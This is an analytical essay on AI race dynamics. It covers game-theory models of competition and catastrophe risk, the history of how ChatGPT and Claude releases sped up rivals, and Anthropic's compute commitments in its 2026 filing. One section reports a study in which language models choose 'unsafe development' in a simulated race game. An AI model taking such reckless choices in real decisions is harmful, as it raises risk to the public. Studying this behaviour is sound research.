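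Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few companies, it can also make AGI safer, because they can spend on safety as well as capability. Once the number of companies exceeds the critical number, more resources make doom more likely.

Two safety-motivated companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, each added a competitor and raised billions of dollars that might not otherwise have gone into frontier AI. Past the critical number, both changes increase the risk, while below it the new money could offset some of the harm done by the extra competitor. Nobody has estimated which side of that number the real industry is on. Several company leaders keep building even though they put the chance of catastrophe at a level where a selfish firm might well prefer that AGI never arrived. Companies past the critical number would do this, but so would a leader who thinks his own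 company's AGI would be much safer than a rival's.

One of the three economists, Polborn, had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In the model in Polborn (2025), the danger arises as soon as there are two competitors, and additional ones make everybody less reckless. More companies mean more danger in most of these models, but a plausible change in how the contest works can reverse that result.

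Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a bleaker version of racing at a loss, in which two players decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes almost everything and the other gets almost nothing, but both suffer if it goes wrong. Tan argues that even the threat of a terrible catastrophe doesn't make both players hold back, and the simplified notation above shows why. A player who deploys expects (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*. A player who waits while the rival deploys gets no prize but still faces the catastrophe, and so expects −*pL*. Deploying is therefore better by (1 − *p*)*V*, which doesn't depend on *L*. Tan calls the conditions under which both players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". It grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because a larger *L* makes deploying a loss in more cases without weakening the incentive to deploy.

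The cancellation works only if *p* is the same whoever deploys. Suppose *V* is 1, *L* is 20, and the chance of catastrophe is 30% if a player deploys now but 25% if it waits and its rival deploys. Deploying is then worth −5.3 and waiting −5, so the player should wait. Now suppose the player thinks its rival is careless and would bring the chance to 35%. Waiting is then worth −7, so the player should deploy. A worse catastrophe would strengthen the reason to wait in the first case and the reason to deploy in the second. A company that thinks it is more careful than its rival therefore becomes keener to race the more it fears catastrophe, which is roughly what Coxon described at Anthropic.

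Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan says the results differ because their players choose before a race has begun, whereas his are already in one. If he is right, founders in 2021 had mostly lost the option of mutual restraint that founders in 2010 had.

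### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the race in months and percentages. In its model, three companies pass through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company devotes a fixed share of its compute, which it chooses, to capability research, 5% to safety research, and the rest to serving customers.

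A company that does more capability research gets through the period sooner but has less safety knowledge at each level of capability. Danger comes both from using powerful models and from training stronger ones whose properties are still unknown. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If all three survive, each keeps its business and one also wins a large commercial prize, which is more likely to go to a company that arrives early. A company that arrives a year before its two rivals, who arrive together, has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three arrive at the same time.

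Gan then calculates how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger for a company to accept it. If one rule binds all three companies, the only drawback of a delay is getting paid later, which he discounts at 0.25% a month. The prize doesn't affect the calculation, because somebody wins it either way. So the companies should keep delaying until another month would reduce the cumulative hazard by less than 0.25 percentage points.

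A company deciding alone has two further reasons to hurry. It bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates, and the other two companies bear the rest. This is the hazard externality, and it triples the amount of danger a month must remove, to 0.75 points. The company would also lose ground in the contest for the prize, which adds another 7.5 points. In general the hurdle is

*Nδ* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

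where *N* is the number of companies, *δ* the monthly discount rate, *κ* the strength of the advantage from arriving a month earlier, and *π* the prize's share of everything at stake. With three companies, *δ* at 0.25%, *κ* at 7.5% and *π* at a half, it comes to about 8.3%, or 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

| Situation in Gan's scenario | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
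| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan calculated only the 69 months. He took the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing companies would spend half their compute on capability research, and set the strength of the contest at whatever value would make them choose that share, so the model isn't evidence that the contest is strong. It shows that if companies raced that fast despite that much danger, something like a prize for speed would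 have to explain it, because neither impatience nor the hazard externality could.

The results are also sensitive to how much a head start matters. If it mattered half as much, the three companies would put only 8% of their compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. If it mattered twice as much, they would put all the compute they didn't use for safety research into capability research.

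Each force's share of the danger depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest alone cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. Removing the hazard externality alone cuts it to 33%. The two forces multiply each other, because a company that ignores two-thirds of the damage it does gives three times as much weight to any private gain from speed. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. In a milder scenario with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, its average share drops to 44%, and the hazard externality matters more.

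The common rule in this model is the one that suits the companies best. In Gan's version of the hazard externality, "everyone else" means the other two companies. The model leaves out what the public would lose in a catastrophe and what it would gain from having better AI sooner. If the public's losses are much larger than its gains, 69 months is still too fast.

It is also strange that companies in the model finish while spending 0.06% of their compute on capability research. They finish because their compute doubles every six months whatever they choose, so after 69 months they have nearly 3,000 times as much as they started with.

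One of Gan's results is more favorable to OpenAI's original promise to encourage publication than the promise's early critics were. If every company published its capability findings at once, nobody could get ahead, because each company's research would speed up all the others equally, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. But this holds only if all the companies publish everything immediately. If one company publishes and the rest keep their work private, the rest can still compete to get ahead. Published work also reaches foreign competitors, which Gan leaves out.

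### People and language models play the race

All of these models assume that players calculate their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead paid people recruited online to play in pairs. They told each player to act for a company in a race for "technological supremacy". The main analysis covers 338 people.

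In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. If both chose safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

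The winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Over nine rounds, the average length under these rules, two players who always chose safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose unsafe would average about 61 units each at the lowest maximum risk, 27 at the middle one and 7 at the highest. Playing unsafe only occasionally is more tempting, because a single unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe. Even at the highest maximum risk, one unsafe move in nine rounds carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so a player who made one against such a rival would average about 99 units.

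Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. People did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%; both groups chose unsafe about 56% of the time. A person's appetite for risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, did not predict how they played. The 10% group, added later, chose unsafe more often, at 64%. The level of risk therefore made some difference, but a small one given how much the risk varied.

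They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. Among players who had just chosen safe, the odds of choosing unsafe next were nearly twice as high if their rival had just chosen unsafe. There was weaker evidence that falling behind, which gives the paper its title, led players to choose unsafe. In the fullest analyses, players who had just chosen safe were more likely to switch to unsafe if they were behind, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one of the two versions and not significant in the other. For players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimated effect of being behind was in the opposite direction. Retaliation or simple copying explains the results better than fear of losing.

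In the experiment, a setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Real companies can pass most of the damage on to others, which should make them more reckless than these players. But they also have far more to lose than a few pounds, and far longer to think about their decisions.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, seven models' rates of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. People averaged 56%. The models also used different strategies. The rival's last move best predicted Claude Sonnet 5's choices, as it did people's, while GPT-5-nano responded most to the gap between the players.

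Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, and unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players. This is the only experimental evidence here on the number of competitors, and it is hard to interpret. When the researchers tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game, it recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven stronger models, which may well have done better. Even so, the models' ranking is weak evidence of which company would behave most safely in a real race.

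### What a careful entrant changes

Most of these models treat an entrant as one more identical player, but Anthropic's defenders say it is different from other AI companies. Jensen and colleagues come closest to testing that defence. They compare selling half-price compute to a safety-conscious player with selling it to that player's rival, which is similar to an investor backing one company over another.

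Whether it is better to help the safety-conscious player depends on what makes it safety-conscious. Suppose it believes safety is hard, while its rival wrongly believes safety is very easy. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the worried player is better when the gap between their beliefs is wide enough, but often makes a disaster more likely when the gap is moderate. If any player can cause a disaster, as Gan also assumes, even a wide gap doesn't guarantee that helping the worried player is better.

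Suppose instead that the careful player simply regards a disaster as worse than its rival does. Under many of the values Jensen and colleagues tried, it is better to subsidise the less careful player. The careful one won't give up much safety even when it is losing, while the careless one sacrifices safety to keep up, so taking pressure off the careless one does more good. This is awkward for anyone who funded OpenAI or Anthropic because their founders feared an AI disaster. But the result assumes that both players want to win and value safety only because a disaster would spoil the prize. Jensen and colleagues note that a player who cared purely about safety would behave differently.

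In Polborn's earlier model, the careful entrant has even less influence. All players end up equally reckless, however much each values the prize, and whether a given level of recklessness can last depends only on the player most inclined to be reckless. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, however, find that a cautious public project can improve matters in some circumstances. UChicago Harris adds that rivals should also slow down if one company convincingly commits to moving more carefully, though in Gan's scenario they slow only part of the way. A private company that has to stay at the frontier will find it harder to make such a commitment believable than a public project, which can tolerate losing customers.

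Gan's figures can also go into the break-even condition. When a third company joins two others, the chance of catastrophe in his scenario rises from 53% to 75%, so *a* is 22 points. Imagine that the third company is so careful that its own AI could never cause a catastrophe, but that it races for the prize as fast as the others. Gan doesn't calculate this case, but his equations allow it. The two rivals have the same incentives as before and keep racing, the total hazard falls by a third, and the chance of catastrophe comes out at about 60%. The world would be in more danger than if the perfectly safe company had stayed out. (This relies on Gan's assumption that, at any given speed, three companies together are no more dangerous than two.)

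A third company could offset the risk it adds through its effect on its rivals. Gan calculates that if all three companies spent 25% of their compute on safety instead of 5%, they would race faster, but the chance of catastrophe would still fall to 53.6%, about the same as with two companies. So in this scenario, a newcomer no safer than its rivals would add almost no net risk if its example caused that fivefold increase across the industry. Such an increase would be demanding, but not absurd from a starting point of 5%. None of these models includes a race to the top that could produce it. Their players respond to one another's speed and spending, but they don't copy safety methods, feel embarrassed by a rival's higher standards or lobby for laws.

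The models also leave out most of what the critics say about money. The companies in Gan's model receive more compute every month whether or not anyone buys their products, and their income from customers doesn't affect their choices. The players in Jensen's model pay for compute but never have to persuade an investor. Nobody in these models has to release a product early to pay for the next data centre. If the need to pay for compute adds pressure, the models understate the harm a new company does.

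The models may also overstate how much an extra competitor intensifies a race. In Gan's model, a third company makes the other two race harder as soon as it exists, because it is one more rival that might win. Real companies have to notice a newcomer and take it seriously before they change their plans, and they may already be going as fast as they can.

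## Whether new safety-minded companies made their rivals go faster

In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed his chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Bill Gates about OpenAI. He was "very, very worried" about competitors' progress in AI (Confino, 2024). The exchange later became a court exhibit (Nadella and Scott, *Thoughts on OpenAI*, 2019). Scott wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain (Google's other AI research group) were interesting for the scale of their ambition, which was driving everything from chips to the design of data centres. Nadella replied that the email explained why he wanted to go ahead. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year.

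People who feared AI had founded two of the three groups Scott named, so in this case safety-motivated companies helped draw in Microsoft, a much larger company. Google Brain alone might have worried Scott just as much, but without OpenAI, Microsoft would have had no comparable independent laboratory to back.

A new company can speed up its rivals by publishing what it learns, training people who later work elsewhere, or releasing a product that shows customers want one. These three things have had very different effects.

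### Scaling and GPT-3

Anthropic has acknowledged its founders' part in the first big jump in scale. The team behind the scaling laws, the curves linking compute to performance, went on to lead OpenAI's effort to train GPT-3. That language model had about 175 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. Some people in Silicon Valley see Amodei as the visionary who pioneered the project, according to Big Technology (2025).

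According to the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on 10,000 of the best available chips at once, when a few dozen chips counted as a lot. Some colleagues argued for growing the models gradually. Amodei thought OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but not release the model immediately, so that it could use its lead to make the model safe. In June 2020 OpenAI began selling outside developers access to GPT-3.

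Researchers at other companies took notice, but few of their bosses did. Hao writes that Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its chips and train one giant model, but that Google's leaders did not take up the idea until after ChatGPT's release. Researchers at Meta asked for similar resources and had to gather what they could themselves. Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu added large language models to their research without dropping other work.

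DeepMind responded more strongly, partly because of Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety work on language models at OpenAI. He moved to DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo there arguing for scaling up language models. GPT-3 then led DeepMind to put more resources into scaling. It's hard to say how much of this was due to the published results and how much to having a colleague who already believed in scaling.

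Safety-minded companies also used their rivals' ideas. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, in 2017, and OpenAI got more out of it than Google did. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally didn't publish its own work on capabilities because it did not want to speed up progress.

A company can't stop its staff from leaving with what they know, as happened when Amodei's group left OpenAI to found Anthropic. According to Hao, the group felt that they had to leave soon or not at all, because the scaling laws implied that the cost of training a competitive model would keep rising. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the AI companies who runs the LessWrong forum, gave an example of what they took with them. He wrote in early 2023 that Anthropic was the only company besides OpenAI with its own system for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method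 behind ChatGPT. He didn't count Anthropic as independent evidence because so many of the same people worked there.

### One chatbot held back, another rushed out

In February 2026 Amodei explained more fully why Anthropic had held back the first Claude in 2022. He said the company had worried that a release would set off an arms race and leave too little time for safety, and he called the decision "very commercially expensive" (Tech Newsday, *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, 2026). This explanation, given four years later, is flattering to the company, but it fits what Anthropic wrote in 2023 about not wanting to speed up the field.

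Anthropic may have helped to start the AI arms race. Reuters reported in June 2026, in an article carried by Inside Retail, that OpenAI was working on two chat projects in 2022 and had considered launching an assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Four people familiar with the matter said he told staff to get a competing product out as fast as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later, on 30 November.

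Other people at OpenAI remember it differently. Two employees, Kim and Fedus, recalled in an article carried by TechYes (2024) that some colleagues wanted to wait for GPT-4 or for something more polished, but that John Schulman, a co-founder, cast the deciding vote for an early release. He and Altman thought it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly. The same article cites a New York Times report that other team members feared a wave of competing bots. Nobody seems to have expected a sensation, and Willison (2025) quotes Brockman telling Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it."

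These accounts are compatible, since Altman could have favoured an early release on principle and still have needed a rumour to make it happen that month. Reuters' sources are anonymous and spoke while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, but there are four of them and the dates are specific.

If they are right, the rumour about Claude brought ChatGPT's release forward by about four months at most, since OpenAI had tentatively planned it for March. It didn't bring forward the underlying technology, because OpenAI was already developing GPT-4. Anthropic may also have delayed the race by not releasing Claude in the summer of 2022. If it had, and the public had taken to Claude as they later took to ChatGPT, the rush would have started several months sooner, though a little-known company's chatbot might have attracted little attention. The delay from keeping Claude back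 could be similar in size to the acceleration caused by the rumour.

### Google's code red

Google could build a chatbot without OpenAI's example. It already had conversational models, including Meena and LaMDA, but had kept them largely to itself. Bouchard, a commentator on AI, attributes this to worries about accuracy, safety and the company's search business, which brought in $175 billion a year. According to an article in Fortune (2023), Microsoft, which sells workplace software, could see at once how to use OpenAI's tools, while the benefits for Google were less clear.

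ChatGPT made waiting look more dangerous to Google than acting. Google reportedly declared a "code red", and in January 2023 Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI. On 6 February, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a test version of a chatbot called Bard, which ran on LaMDA (Fortune, 2023). The announcement came one day before Microsoft planned to unveil a version of its Bing search engine with ChatGPT in it, according to Search Engine Land, which also reports that Google had called in its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to help. According to Quartz, the AI team had 100 days to build a competitor. Sissie Hsiao, the Google manager in charge, described the aim as "quality over speed, but fast".

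Briefly's *Google is now the best at AI* says that Pichai later denied declaring a "code red". Google's behaviour still changed. A news report reposted by Kowatek cites the New York Times as finding that Google proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of possible harms.

At first, Google mainly released what it already had sooner. This sped up products but didn't necessarily bring powerful AI any closer. But Google then merged Google Brain with DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge of a combined effort on large language models, which changed what its best researchers worked on and what most of its chips were used for. By Briefly's estimate, Google took just under three years to overtake OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026) reported that 900 million people were regularly using Google's Gemini chatbot in May 2026, more than twice as many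 as a year earlier.

Hao found the same pattern at Meta and in China. Mark Zuckerberg regretted sitting out the trend and committed Meta's full resources to it. Chinese companies and investors began enthusiastically funding very large models once they could see a way to earn the money back. A Chinese researcher told her that before then, no team in China, however good, could have raised even $1 billion without specifying what the technology would look like and what it was for.

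All these companies had the recipe from GPT-3 two and a half years before ChatGPT, but their leaders changed their minds when they saw a product with millions of users. The release of ChatGPT was therefore probably a stronger cause than the publication of the scaling laws, for which critics blame the safety-minded companies. Without the scaling laws, though, OpenAI might never have had a product to release.

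### Claude 3

Anthropic's releases stayed behind OpenAI's in overall ability for about a year, although in 2023 Claude could read around 75,000 words at once, several times more than ChatGPT. On 4 March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3, which it said set "new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks" (AIwire, *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family*, 2024). In *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, Willison (2024) called it a very big deal that the largest version, Opus, had consistently beaten GPT-4 on Anthropic's reported scores. No other model had done so in the year since GPT-4's release.

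Some of Anthropic's supporters thought it had promised not to release models that advanced the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, reportedly came away from talks with Amodei believing that no launch would advance it meaningfully. The essayist Gwern said a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022 had left him with a similar impression. He understood that Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research but release only second-best ones to the public, and would wait for somebody else to raise the standard before catching up.

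An Anthropic employee replied that he had talked regularly with senior staff before joining and had never heard anyone say this. He remembered general thoughts about strategy that were clearly not commitments, and he attributed the rest to honest miscommunication and to claims changing as people repeated them. Anthropic had written only that it aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", and nobody has produced a written promise. But two well-informed people formed much the same belief, it matched how Anthropic behaved until 2024, and critics complained that Anthropic never publicly cleared up the confusion.

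The argument was mostly about whether Anthropic could be trusted. There is much less evidence that Claude 3 made anyone go faster. In an analysis fairly sympathetic to Anthropic, one forum member thought OpenAI was unlikely to release its next model sooner. The writer reasoned that OpenAI might learn something by working out how Anthropic got its results, but it probably knew the methods already, and Google had published strong scores for Gemini Ultra before Claude 3 appeared. The writer thought that, at worst, leaked know-how might bring powerful AI forward by three months.

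Another defender argued that Claude 3 could even slow the race, because competition between similar models would lower profits and split investment among several companies. Without an equal, OpenAI could charge what it liked and attract far more money. Competition might have that effect in a mature industry, but it doesn't seem to have deterred investors so far. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, and OpenAI was aiming for a valuation of around $1 trillion.

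### Were the rivals already at full speed?

Defenders of the newer companies say that a release changes little when everyone is already racing as hard as they can. In a 2023 online debate, one defender argued that the companies active before ChatGPT had enough money to go at close to maximum speed in the months between ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that with so many competitors, there would be plenty of pressure whatever any one of them did. A critic replied that OpenAI and Anthropic had almost no other competitors at their level, and that without Anthropic, OpenAI could have slowed down for a while after ChatGPT.

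The defence fails for Google in 2022, when the company had the models, chips and money but was choosing not to use them. It works better after February 2023, when Google and Microsoft had both committed to competing. The defender in that debate said he had worried about this kind of acceleration in mid-2022, but a year later he thought a careful company could do much less further damage because ChatGPT was already out. The defence is therefore stronger for xAI, a latecomer, than for OpenAI.

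A company already working as fast as it can may still change direction when it sees what works for a rival. Reuters reports that Amodei moved researchers on to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, around the end of 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. A year later Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, its programming tool, and OpenAI put more resources into its own. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-testing company Arena, said that whenever one of the two releases something, people bet that the other will soon follow. Following each other's successes speeds up the field even if neither company works harder, because each spends less time on approaches that don't work.

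### Estimates in weeks, months and years

The most careful public attempt to quantify the acceleration is a debate in the comments on Paul Christiano's blog post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). In the post, Christiano defended his decision to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI. He guessed that his work there between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Habryka objected that ChatGPT depended on that work and had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, which he thought was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

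Habryka estimated total investment in AI in 2023, very broadly defined, at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would add 2% to 5%. Christiano thought an increase of that size could bring powerful AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than one week if it lasted only a year. Allowing for other effects, he guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the delay would have been 8 to 16 weeks. He expected the extra money to go more directly into pursuing AGI than most AI spending does, and to count for three to five times as much. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race.

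The numbers reflect a disagreement between Christiano and Habryka about how history works. Christiano thinks fundamentals matter most, while Habryka thinks more depends on chance and individual decisions. Christiano thinks ChatGPT showed people how good language models already were, and that they would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 arrived. He also complained that if everyone credited with a large effect on AI investment really had one, the effects would add up to far more than the total.

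One commenter pointed out that such effects can legitimately add up to more than the total. If neither of two co-founders would have started a company without the other, each is responsible for all of it. The effects can also add up to less than the total. OpenAI can say that Anthropic had a chatbot and would soon have released it, and Anthropic can say that OpenAI was already planning one for March. Both may be right, in which case removing either company would have delayed the rush by only a few months, even though the two companies together started it.

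The critic in the 2023 debate guessed that Anthropic alone had brought powerful AI forward by three to five months, mostly because he believed its existence had made OpenAI release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier. Reuters' later reporting supports him on ChatGPT. His opponent replied that releasing a product some months earlier is very different from bringing powerful AI forward by as much, especially if GPT-4 would have come out at the same time regardless. He added that governments would also have started paying attention later if ChatGPT had come out later. The critic thought powerful AI would arrive earlier by at least as much as the product had, since early investment and talent compound. But if some product was bound to set off the boom, releasing it three months earlier shouldn't bring later developments forward by more than three months.

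The guesses for OpenAI are much larger. One critic of Anthropic's founders wrote that OpenAI's existence brought a ChatGPT-like product forward by at least a few years, because no other company was prepared to scale up language models so aggressively. Hao's reporting on Google, Meta and China supports this. Google's stock of unreleased chatbots counts against it, since one impatient executive could have released LaMDA. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten illustrated the delay that restraint might bring by asking in 2022 whether people would rather OpenAI reached superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook did in 2044. He added that he had made up the dates and that the real ones might be 2030 and 2060.

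These estimates are only informed guesses, because nobody has a tested method for turning investment or product launches into a date for powerful AI. They can still show roughly how large *a*, the risk a company adds through speed, might be. Suppose, for illustration, that each month of lost time adds half a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Time lost | Risk added |
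| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano | Release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 0.1–0.5 points |
| Habryka | Release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | 0.9–1.8 points |
| Critic in the 2023 debate | Anthropic's existence, up to 2023 | 3–5 months | 1.5–2.5 points |

In the earlier example, a company that was 15 points safer than its rivals and had a one-in-three chance of being first could add up to 5 points of risk through speed and still do good. Even the critic's estimate puts Anthropic well below that limit. If Anthropic is only 5 points safer, the limit falls to 1.7 points, and the critic's range runs from below that limit to above it. OpenAI is in a weaker position, because three years at the same rate would add 18 points, more than any limit in the example. However, that figure assumes that powerful AI was brought forward by as much as the chatbot was, which is doubtful.

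Counting every month as half a point is also too simple, because some months matter more than others. Christiano argued that losing a week in 2018 did little harm, since so few people were then working to reduce the risk. Early progress shortens the years when little of that work is being done and leaves the later, busier years about as long as before. Amodei's remark about studying bacteria to understand human psychology implies the same. If they are right, the acceleration of 2019 to 2023 did fairly little harm, but losing the same number of months now would do a lot.

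The table also leaves out the entry of more companies into the race, which Habryka said was his biggest worry about ChatGPT apart from the lost time. Moving the starting date is only part of *a*. In Gan's scenario, a third company adds 22 points, all during the takeoff period, which had not begun when any of these people made their estimates.

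## How paying for computing power creates commercial pressure

The need to pay its own bills might make a company hurry even when no rival has just released anything. Unlike the companies in Gan's model, real ones sign contracts for compute years in advance and must then find the money. Outsiders can now check Anthropic's figures because on 26 October 2026 it published its S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. It added more figures on 2 and 10 November, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

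The critics argue that Anthropic reserves compute long before it knows how much it will need, and owes the money even if customers leave. They say its revenue therefore has to grow, which happens only if it keeps releasing better models. If all of this is true, Anthropic has a financial reason to release a new model whether or not the model is safe.

### Contracts that Anthropic can't cancel

Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. When customers wanted more than it could supply in the third quarter of 2026, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at significantly higher prices. A company that expects to grow therefore has a reason to order too much rather than too little.

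Anthropic orders much of its compute under non-cancellable commitments, which require it to pay whether or not it uses the compute. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* quotes the company on its deal with Google: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Its deal with Amazon has similar terms.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic can leave its main agreements with Google and Amazon only if the supplier breaches the contract and fails to fix it, and its equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom only after a default. Its deal with SpaceX, which now owns Musk's xAI, is easier to leave. SpaceX will rent Nvidia chips to Anthropic for about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and Anthropic can end the deal on 90 days' notice once its initial periods run out in January and March 2027.

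Anthropic has promised to make payments as late as 2045 out of income that customers could withdraw within months. Customers who pay by usage brought in 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) notes that many have no long-term contract and that five customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue.

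### Why the published totals differ

Journalists' estimates of Anthropic's commitments range from $417 billion to $901 billion, mostly because they count different things. The lowest figure, in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, covers contracts signed since late 2025 and leaves out any that Anthropic can cancel or has only planned.

The $518 billion that CNA reported comes from a confidential draft of the filing, which Reuters saw in September. That sum covers six partners, and about 80% of it is non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. That share matches the contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom, which total $414 billion. The rest is up to $84.5 billion for xAI's chips, which is largely cancellable, and about $20 billion for AMD chips.

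Muppidi and Hirsch report a New York Times tally of $807 billion, which counts the contracts in the public filing at their upper limits, including some that depend on how much capacity the suppliers deliver. By then Anthropic had also expanded its deal with SpaceX to as much as $120.5 billion.

Anthropic put its total at $895.4 billion on 2 November. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that this leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion in likely payments that have no fixed price. The New York Times tally includes most of those payments, which makes the gap between the two totals look smaller than it is. Counted the same way, Anthropic's total is roughly $260 billion larger, presumably because it covers contracts that the first filing did not describe. Anthropic raised its total to $900.9 billion on 10 November.

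The payment dates matter more than the total for judging commercial pressure, because having some bills due in 2045 doesn't help a company that can't pay in 2028. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is due within 12 months of 30 September 2026, and about half of the total by the end of 2030.

### How fast revenue has to grow

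In the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion on compute. That was 55% of revenue, down from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. In the third quarter revenue reached $16.96 billion, but compute rose to 58% of it, and a small operating profit in the second quarter became a $567 million loss. (The headline net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half was mostly an accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did.)

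At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic brings in about $68 billion a year and spends $39 billion on compute and $23 billion on everything else, excluding a one-off $2 billion charge for donations. The compute contracts it has already signed come to about $70 billion in the first year, then average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. By a rough estimate, if other costs stayed the same, Anthropic would then need about $139 billion a year to break even, roughly twice what it brings in now.

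Doubling revenue is a modest goal for a company whose quarterly revenue had just grown about 12-fold in a year. Mint's *Anthropic mulls new AI model ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic forecasts revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. But the estimate assumes Anthropic buys no more compute than it has already ordered, which is unlikely for a company trying to stay at the frontier. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that annual revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the commitments, and that Anthropic could struggle if demand for its products has little room to grow.

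Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available bank credit at the end of September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. It expected to raise about $84.6 billion more by selling shares, for a total of about $230 billion. If revenue never grew again, that would cover the shortfall into 2030. If revenue fell by half and stayed there, the money would last until about the spring of 2029. Lenders and shareholders would react long before then, but Anthropic would also cut costs and could cancel the SpaceX deal.

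These sums also suggest how much it would cost to delay a model. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If a three-month delay wiped out a rise of that size, and customers came back afterwards, it would cost the company about 2% of its reserves. Anthropic can therefore afford to delay a model that fails its safety tests. Its bills do little to justify releasing such a model, though they do much more to explain why the company would resist slowing down alone for several years.

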